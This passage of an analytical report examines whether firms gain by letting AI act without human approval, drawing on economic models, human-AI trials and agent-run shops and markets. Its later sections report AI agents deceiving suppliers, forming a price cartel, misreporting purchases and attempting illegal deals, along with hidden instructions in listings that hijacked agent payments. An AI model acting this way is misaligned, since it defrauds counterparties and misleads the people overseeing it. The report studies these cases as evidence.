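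To a single firm, automating another job is worth 65, minus the cost of fitting AI into it. In the example, this cost rises steadily from 0 for the first job to 100 for the last, so each firm automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop at 35%.

| What a firm does | What the other six do | Change in its profit per original job |
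|---|---|---|
| Automates 35% | Automate 35% | +6.1 |
| Automates 65% | Automate 65% | +1.6 |
| Automates 35% | Automate 65% | −2.9 |
| Automates nothing | Automate 65% | −19.5 |

The changes are relative to a world in which nobody automates. When all the firms automate 65% of their jobs, none is ahead and each earns less than it would if all had stopped at 35%. But a firm that refuses to automate does much worse, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales and it saves nothing on wages. Compared with matching its rivals at 65%, a firm gives up 4.5 per job if it alone stops at 35%, and about 21 if it automates nothing.

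Better AI makes the race more intense. If AI also produces more than a worker does, each firm expects to win market share by automating further, but all of them do so and the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. They argue that voluntary restraint fails because every firm gains by breaking an agreement. A tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose, or 30 in the example, would reduce automation to 35%. The tax would have to be higher if AI produced more than workers do.

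The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Few people spend half their income on the products of the industry they work in, so the illustration fits a whole economy better than a single industry. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Over-automation shrinks if they spend some, and the result reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the effect may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly enough. The model also covers only the breadth of delegation, so it doesn't show that a firm must let its AI act without approval.

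*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm lets AI choose its business model. Each AI learns only from the strategies its own firm has tried. It eventually predicts their results almost perfectly and stops experimenting, even if a better strategy remains untried. Profits can stay high because firms often do better by differing from one another than by copying.

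In this model, a manager can get ahead by giving the AI a new kind of business to consider. This suggests that a firm could gain by keeping some human authority over strategy. But the paper assumes, but doesn't show, that people can think of possibilities outside the AI's catalogue. It also finds that managers have little reason to intervene while profits are good.

### What it costs to stay in control

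Paul Christiano has examined what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, under which people could stay in control and still compete. Suppose an AI pursuing its own aims finds an effective way to gain money or influence. The assumption is that people with similar resources, and AI faithful to them, could gain about as much by using a similar strategy, and decide later what to do with their gains. If so, people who started with 99% of the world's resources would still control about 99% at the end.

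On this view, people can delegate a great deal of authority without losing control. They wouldn't approve each action, but their AI would keep them informed and let them correct it or take back its powers. If so, an organisation may not have to choose between competing and staying in charge, though routine human approval might still be too slow.

The assumption could fail in several ways. People might be unable to judge a strategy they don't understand. If an AI recommends a way of pricing flood insurance that no actuary can follow, the insurer must either trust the AI or give up the possible gain. A faithful AI may refuse to use some strategies that work well for others, such as fraud or threats, as Hendrycks also pointed out. Some people may hand their resources to an unfaithful AI because doing so seems profitable, which may force everyone else to spend money protecting themselves from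 it.

Any loss from controlling AI threatens careful organisations mainly if it is large and recurs every year. Suppose these organisations start with 90% of an industry. If making their AI faithful uses up 5% of their resources once, their share falls to 89.5% and stays there. If it lowers their annual growth rate by one percentage point, they keep more than half of the industry for about 220 years. If it lowers that rate by five points, they lose their majority after 44 years.

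Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and help them keep up with competition. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* supports the idea but denies that it is a complete solution, partly because purely economic approaches ignore where people's preferences come from. An AI could serve its user's wishes perfectly after other AI systems had shaped those wishes, for example through advertising or companionship. The user's wealth would be safe, but the user might not have meaningful control.

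### Selection among states

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) applies a similar theory of competition to states. No higher authority protects them, so states that handle threats badly suffer, and others copy the military methods of the most successful. Waltz expected this competition to make states more alike. If delegating to AI made armies or economies much stronger, his theory would predict that other states would delegate too, even if they preferred not to.

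But selection among states rarely eliminates the losers, and Waltz himself noted that states disappear far less often than firms. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal observes that about half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone, but that few have disappeared since 1945. She attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest. Unlike a badly run firm, which eventually runs out of money, a badly run state can usually keep its territory and its seat at the United Nations.

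States can still lose a great deal without disappearing. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 5 percentage points faster each year, it will be about twice as large as the other after 14 years. It can then afford a bigger army and offer more to its allies. The slower state may have to accept trade terms or security arrangements that it would once have refused. Critch describes something closer to this gradual decline than to disappearance when he writes of stricter countries losing significance. A government in this position has years to notice that it is falling behind and to copy what works, and it may copy its rival's use of AI while still requiring human approval.

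Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, have been especially likely to lose their independence. Such a state may feel it can't risk even a brief military disadvantage, while a large country with oceans on either side can wait to see whether its rivals' experiments succeed. The norm against conquest also protects states only while powerful countries respect it, so a state that doubts they will keep doing so has more reason to match its neighbours' weapons.

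## Experiments on people working with AI and on removing human review

The case for human review depends on reviewers catching errors. The earlier cost example assumed that they catch half. Researchers can test this by giving the same tasks to people, to AI, and to people working with AI.

An AI that outperforms a person may still do better when a person reviews its work. For example, an AI may diagnose more accurately than a doctor and still make mistakes that the doctor would catch. Experiments in which AI beats people therefore support giving it more tasks, but they don't support letting it act without review unless they also show that AI alone does at least as well as AI whose work a person reviews.

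### What people add on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

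The outcome depended heavily on which of them that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One team of researchers produced both outcomes with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
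| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a firm's reviewers help least on the tasks where AI performs better than they do.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, which suggests that such aids may not make review more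 effective.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and in most decision tasks the person and the AI both answered the whole question. Companies can instead divide the work. An insurer, for example, might let AI settle routine claims and send only the unusual ones to an employee. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. In those, the person and the AI together did slightly better than whichever of them did better alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

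*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate the most advanced language models and mostly tested systems that sort items into categories. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers newer work and finds a similar pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. Only 171 of those comparisons, about 9%, also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. There is therefore much less evidence on whether people improve AI's results than on whether AI improves people's. Even the 171 comparisons don't all bear on removing review, since in some of them the person alone may have done better than the AI alone.

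Some recent results favour keeping human review. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order, each starting with a conventional formula. After that, a person decided, a language model decided, or the model made a proposal and a person had the final say. Averaged over three inventory problems, combining the model's proposal with human review scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements. A retailer would still have to compare that gain with the reviewer's wages.

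### Consultants who handed over the whole task

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 staff of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) chose to work with AI. In most experiments, the researchers make that choice. The consultants had access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They read interview notes and business data about a fictional company, recommended one of its three brands for investment, and wrote a memo to its chief executive.

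About 27% of the professionals, the "self-automators", gave GPT-4 the data and instructions and accepted its output with few or no changes. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of this group changed nothing. Another 14%, the "centaurs", did the analysis themselves and asked for specific help. One centaur asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then calculated it in a spreadsheet. The remaining 60%, the "cyborgs", worked back and forth with GPT-4 throughout, challenging some suggestions and following others.

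The centaurs picked the right brand most often. The self-automators worked fast but wrote less persuasive memos than the other groups. The cyborgs' memos were about as persuasive as the centaurs', but GPT-4's confident justifications sometimes convinced the cyborgs of a wrong answer even after they had asked it to check its work.

Centaurs also deepened their knowledge of business analysis and cyborgs became better at using AI, while self-automators improved at neither. A firm whose staff hand over whole tasks might therefore save time now but have weaker reviewers later. However, the experiment covered only a single task, so it can't show how skills would change over a career.

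The accuracy result is hard to interpret because the consultants chose how to use GPT-4. Careful or able consultants may have been more likely to work as centaurs, and they might have done well however they used it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by assigning access to AI at random. It studied 758 BCG consultants, about half of whom worked on a similar brand case. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) gives the accuracy of each group.

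| | Chose the right brand | Average time | Graders' score for reasoning and clarity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a lesson in prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Graders who didn't know which brand was correct preferred the memos that consultants wrote with AI, even among memos that recommended the wrong brand. A manager who judged the work by reading the memos would have concluded that AI had improved it.

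The researchers chose the brand case because they expected GPT-4 to do badly on it, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary work. On 18 other consulting tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished more of the work, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. Newer models may well solve the brand case. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can't show what the consultants added to GPT-4's answer. It does show that capable people can fail as reviewers. The interview notes contained the clue that GPT-4 had missed, and most consultants working without AI found it.

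Questioning an AI is not a reliable way to check its work. The MIT Sloan School of Management describes a study in which 72 BCG employees worked on a similar case, and researchers classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies when employees tried to validate its output. A reviewer who asks an AI to justify its answer may become more confident in that answer without having checked anything.

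### Software developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers (METR 2026). In the trial of early 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A company that asks its staff whether AI makes them faster could therefore conclude that it does when it actually slows them down.

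METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found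 it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The measured slowdown may therefore overstate the slowdown across all of the developers' work.

Time per task may also be the wrong measure for people who supervise agents. A developer who oversees three agents at once could finish twice as many tasks in a day even if each task took 50% longer. Neither trial let AI change the software without the developer, so neither tested whether review was worth the time it took.

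### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Medical trials come closer to testing this, because several have measured AI both with and without a doctor. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

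The comparison makes GPT-4 look better than it is, for two reasons. The researchers wrote its prompt carefully, while the doctors had no training in how to use the model. Somebody had also already examined the patients and chosen the facts to include in each case, which a doctor in a clinic has to do before any AI can make a diagnosis.

In a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors what should be done for a patient, such as whether to order a further test. This time, doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case. On these scores alone, a hospital could have removed the doctor without lowering quality, but the confidence interval allowed for a difference of 7 to 9 points in either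 direction, which could mean serious harm to some patients.

The MASAI trial tested reduced human review in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. AI rated the cancer risk of scans from about half of the more than 100,000 women in the trial. Among these scans, two radiologists read those with the highest risk and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the AI-supported procedure required 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure.

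So a health service could remove much of its human review and get better results. But in the trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them to examine. The result supports focusing human review on the cases that need it most, which is different from letting the AI act alone.

### Persuasion at machine speed

AI has clearly outperformed skilled people in trials of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy by text message with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics, prepare in advance and win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and AI shifted them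 by 4.6 points more.

AI also increased donations more than professional fundraisers did. After a conversation, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote almost 300 in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. It only tied with the debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

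This result doesn't show whether human approval would remove the advantage, because the restriction changed both the speed and the length of messages, while approval only has to slow them down. If the number of claims matters most, a campaign could keep much of the benefit by having someone approve long messages after a short delay. Hackenburg and colleagues tested five groups of human persuaders and two versions of the AI, but they did not test an AI whose messages a person reviewed.

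Properly fact-checking an AI's claims would take an organisation longer and might bring no immediate reward, because people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and found both about equally persuasive. This supports the concern that organisations can gain a competitive advantage by dropping controls, at least until a false claim leads to a scandal or a lawsuit.

### Chess, where the human edge faded

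Chess is unusually useful for separating whether AI outperforms people from whether it still benefits from their help, because people, engines and teams of both can play by the same rules. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Teams of people and engines did better than the strongest engines playing alone. Two American amateurs using three computers won, and Kasparov credits their skill in directing the computers' analysis. For several years after engines could beat the best players, they still played better with human help.

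That edge has since shrunk, probably to very little. The strongest engines now have ratings hundreds of points above any human player's. Correspondence chess lets players consult engines and take days over a move, and almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. Both sides in these games are a person with an engine, so the results don't show how such a team would do against an engine alone, and contests of that kind are now rare. But if human judgement still added much, the better players should win more often. In fast games, a person who had to approve every move would only lose time.

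Chess supports the prediction that a reviewer's contribution can disappear as AI improves. But chess is an easy case for AI, because the rules define what counts as winning and a terrible move can lose at most one game. Companies seldom have such clear goals or such limited losses from a bad decision.

### From a trial to a contest between organisations

Short trials tend to miss the errors that make review most valuable. If an AI makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including one.

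Trials may also overstate how well human review works, because people check more carefully when they know researchers are watching. In Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, Hila Lifshitz, a researcher on the study of 244 consultants, says many workplaces have more people who copy and paste AI output than the study did.

Even a perfect comparison of reviewed and unreviewed AI on one task would leave out most of what determines who wins a competition. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time a company needs to release a new product. If AI cuts coding time by 18%, the product comes out only about 5% sooner, and rivals with the same AI can match that.

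In the persuasion trials, each conversation had a single persuader arguing for a set position. No rival AI argued the other side, as one might in an election where every party uses AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in such a contest the companies supplying the AI could gain influence, because they decide which positions it will argue for. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A party that wins voters over months before an election may therefore lose most of them before the vote, while a charity keeps the donations it has already raised.

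To test whether removing human review gives a competitive advantage, researchers would need to randomly assign whole organisations to keep or drop human approval, give them the same AI, and let them compete for the same customers. The trial would have to last long enough for rivals to respond and for rare errors to occur. Experiments in which AI agents trade without people can include rivals at much lower cost, but they simulate organisations instead of studying real ones.

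## Experiments in which AI agents trade and run businesses

Since 2025, companies and researchers have let AI agents haggle over second-hand goods, run small shops and compete in simulated markets, mostly without anyone approving each action. These experiments test whether AI can do business when it has the authority to make decisions as well as carry out tasks.

### Better and worse agents in the same market

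In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a marketplace for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an AI agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, bargained and closed deals in the company's messaging system. They never asked the employees to confirm a deal, and the employees couldn't intervene.

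Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of them. The agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. All agents in that copy and one other used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Employees did not know which model they had.

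In the mixed markets, employees with Opus agents completed about two more deals than those with Haiku agents. Opus agents also got better prices for the same item, receiving $2.68 more as sellers and paying $2.45 less as buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate Opus's price advantage, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have found better opportunities.

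Employees with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance. A firm could likewise pay slightly too much on every purchase without finding out, because it sees only the price its own agent obtained.

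All 69 employees delegated heavily and to the same degree, so the experiment varied the quality of the agent, not the amount of delegation. Two firms that delegate equally can therefore get different results, and a firm may lose money by handing its purchasing to a weaker AI than its suppliers use. The better price also came at the other party's expense. If both sides buy the better model, neither has a bargaining advantage, although both may still save time.

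The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade small items with colleagues, so strangers with more at stake might have bargained differently. Because no employee bargained in person, the experiment can't show whether the agents got better prices than their owners would have. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a purchase he would almost certainly have stopped.

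### A shop in the office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with a fridge, some baskets and a payment screen. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop. It sold snacks and drinks, and later cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, after an employee asked for one as a joke.

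The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost nearly 20% of its value in about a month, according to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, announced an end to the codes, and brought them back within days. When somebody offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

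The results improved in a second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the company introduced newer models and better tools, including a display of what Claudius had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to check costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which generally led to higher prices and longer waits. The shop therefore did better partly by becoming slower, which counts somewhat against the view that speed is the main benefit of letting AI act alone.

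Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the boss approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the boss. Both agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A firm that replaces its human approvers with AI to save time could have this problem too, unless the approving AI makes different mistakes from the AI it checks.

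Claudius never had full authority, because it couldn't make payments and a person had to check each purchase. Staff also stopped it from offering a colleague $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the shop. They stopped both agents from agreeing to sell onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed during the same months and the customers had grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts.

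Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where the customers were less gentle. The shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. The reporters talked the AI into giving away its whole stock. A business that deals with the public has to expect some customers like this, and they can keep exploiting any weakness they find in an AI that acts alone until somebody fixes it.

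### A shop on the street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, Luna had a budget of $100,000, a credit card and the task of making a profit. It interviewed and hired two employees by phone, and found painters and a builder. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It once failed to schedule any staff, and the shop closed for three days. The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks.

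The San Francisco store run by the AI Luna was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The month before, Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder of it before the dismissal. New shops often lose money under human managers too, so the losses alone don't prove that Luna is a worse manager than a person would be.

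Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, is much more optimistic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as doubting that people could do much better than AI at running the vending machine. He expects the main danger to established companies to come from new companies with almost no people, and he thinks AI could replace the people in a company like Walmart in about two years. These predictions amount to a direct claim that delegating work to AI gives firms a competitive advantage, but Petersson has a business interest in that claim and offered no comparison with a shop run by people.

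Lichtenberg also describes a less successful test, in which about 25 journalists asked another of Andon Labs' agents to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson acknowledged that it does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred at once. This weakness is important because proponents of heavy delegation expect AI to win partly by handling more work than people can. Companies may be able to reduce it by dividing the work among several agents, as Andon Labs does in its shops.

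### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let researchers repeat the same contest with many models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. Each model starts with $500 and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about $15,500.

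In another version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both versions.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

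All three ended with 12% to 27% less when they had to compete. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. As in Anthropic's marketplace, every competitor delegated everything, and the more capable model did better. A newer model isn't always more capable at this task, since Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor, Opus 5.

All three models made some of their money by deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Opus 5 had earlier fabricated bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

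Hendrycks's argument that a less scrupulous AI has more options, and so tends to do better, seems to fit one of these results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 engaged in less price-fixing than earlier models and none of their kind of deception, but also earned less. This could be an example of control reducing performance. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs' robotics series, so it may have been less capable. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still finished last of the three models in the table when each ran alone. The scoring also favours dishonesty, because a lawsuit that arrives after the simulated year can't reduce the final balance.

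### Markets that reward the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft built a larger simulated market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. They tested it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music, and the customer's agent had to find the cheapest restaurant that offered both. The agent could search, exchange messages with restaurants, receive offers and pay.

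A customer's gain was the value of the order minus its price. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price, or at zero if anything the customer wanted was missing. If a meal costs $15 on average, an agent that finds the right one for $12 gains its customer $18, while an agent that pays $12 at a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted loses the customer $12.

When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than a simple rule of buying the dish wherever it was cheapest. But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

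The agents also tended strongly to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model, they chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors, but the first offer was still 4.5 times as likely to win as the third.

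Of the results from these experiments, this one gives a business the best reason to drop human approval. A restaurant whose manager checked every offer before it was sent would lose most of its sales to restaurants that answered at once, even if its food was better or cheaper. However, the manager could approve a price list in advance and let the AI send offers that follow it. The advantage of answering first also comes from a flaw in the customers' agents, and a marketplace could remove that advantage by making the agents wait for several offers before paying.

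Some agents were easy to cheat. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to businesses' descriptions. When the agents ran on GPT-4o or some smaller models, the hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these manipulations almost completely. The models date from 2025. The agents also couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so cheating a customer didn't hurt a business's reputation.

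Even if everyone uses AI agents to bargain, a firm might still get ahead by instructing its agent well. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), researchers held an international competition in which people wrote and repeatedly refined instructions for AI negotiators. They modelled it on political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament for strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They conclude that established theories of human negotiation remain useful when AI agents negotiate with each other, but don't fully explain what happens.

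In Anthropic's marketplace, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on how much it sold or what it paid. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with evidence from Imas and colleagues that instructions matter. Perhaps instructions matter more when people can revise them after seeing results, which Anthropic's employees couldn't do.

### The missing human competitor

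The first step of the claim is that delegation improves performance. These experiments show that AI agents can complete deals and keep a simple business going, and that newer models with better tools usually earn more. But earning more than older models doesn't show that they outperform human managers. In none of the experiments does a business that delegates to AI compete with one run by people.

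The researchers were mostly studying other questions, which they could answer without human competitors. Anthropic tested whether an AI could run a shop at all and whether a stronger model would bargain better, and Bansal and colleagues studied how to design a market for AI agents. Human competitors would also have been slow and expensive. A person playing Vending-Bench, for example, would have to make a year's worth of decisions in every run.

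Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 a year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made. If the estimate is right, a skilled person would make about $47,500 a year more than the best AI before wages, so an owner could still prefer the AI if the person cost more than that. An ordinary manager might make much less than $63,000.

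Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one, to see where the AI fails. This would be a cheap way to compare the AI's decisions with the managers'. But the AI's decisions wouldn't affect real customers or competitors, so the company would have to guess how much those decisions would have earned. Bansal and colleagues propose extending their simulated market so that people can sell in it too. For example, a human designer could then compete with an AI designer for customers.

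## Company data: do firms that delegate more perform better?

Real companies compete with others that delegate less, so company data allows a comparison with human-run rivals, which the experiments on AI agents lack. But this comparison is hard to interpret because companies choose how much to delegate, and those that delegate more work often differ in other ways too.

### Profits at large American firms

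Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. They collected the paragraphs about AI from the firms' annual reports to the US securities regulator between 2016 and 2025. A language model then scored each firm's adoption in each year on a scale from 1 (no reported use of AI) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and operations). They used annual reports because the law forbids materially false statements in them, which should limit exaggeration.

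In 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5 and 10% scored 4. Two-thirds of these high scorers were technology firms. The table compares net profit margins (profit as a share of revenue) with those of firms that scored 1, after adjusting for the year and for lasting differences between firms.

| Score | How the firm uses AI | Margin outside technology, percentage points | Margin in technology, percentage points |
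|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explores it | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| 3 | Has it in particular products or processes | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| 4 | Uses it in production and expects savings or revenue | +2.4 | +4.3 |
| 5 | Has it at the core of strategy and operations | +12.6 | +5.0 |

Only the differences for scores 3 and 5 are statistically significant. Outside technology, margins were lower at firms that had begun to use AI and much higher at the few that had built their business around it, a pattern economists call a J-curve. When Yu and colleagues compared firms only with others in the same sector and year, the dip was no longer significant. In that comparison, the gain at score 5 was 15 points outside technology and 2.6 points in technology.

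A gain of 12 to 15 points would be very large, but only 19 firms outside technology reached score 5, and a few unusual firms can skew the average of such a small group. In the same data, deep adoption outside technology also seemed to lower firms' stock market valuations. Yu and colleagues traced most of that effect to two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, which had problems with demand or customer growth while adopting AI.

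Revenue per employee was no higher at firms that scored 5 than at firms that scored 1, and it was about 4% lower at firms that scored 2 or 3. Firms with deep adoption also employed more people. If AI were already letting these firms do the same work with fewer people, revenue per employee should have risen. Their margins may have risen for another reason, such as cheaper supplies, or the savings on staff may come later.

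The scores also reflect what firms write about AI, which can differ from what they delegate to it. Apple scored 1 in every year, although its phones have long relied on machine learning. Amphenol, which makes electronic connectors, went from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025 as AI data centres became a major market for its products. Its profits could grow because other companies use AI, even if it delegated no work to AI. Yu and colleagues checked their scores against a government survey and a payment company's records, and found that all three largely agree on which industries use the most AI. That check doesn't test whether the scores rank firms within an industry correctly.

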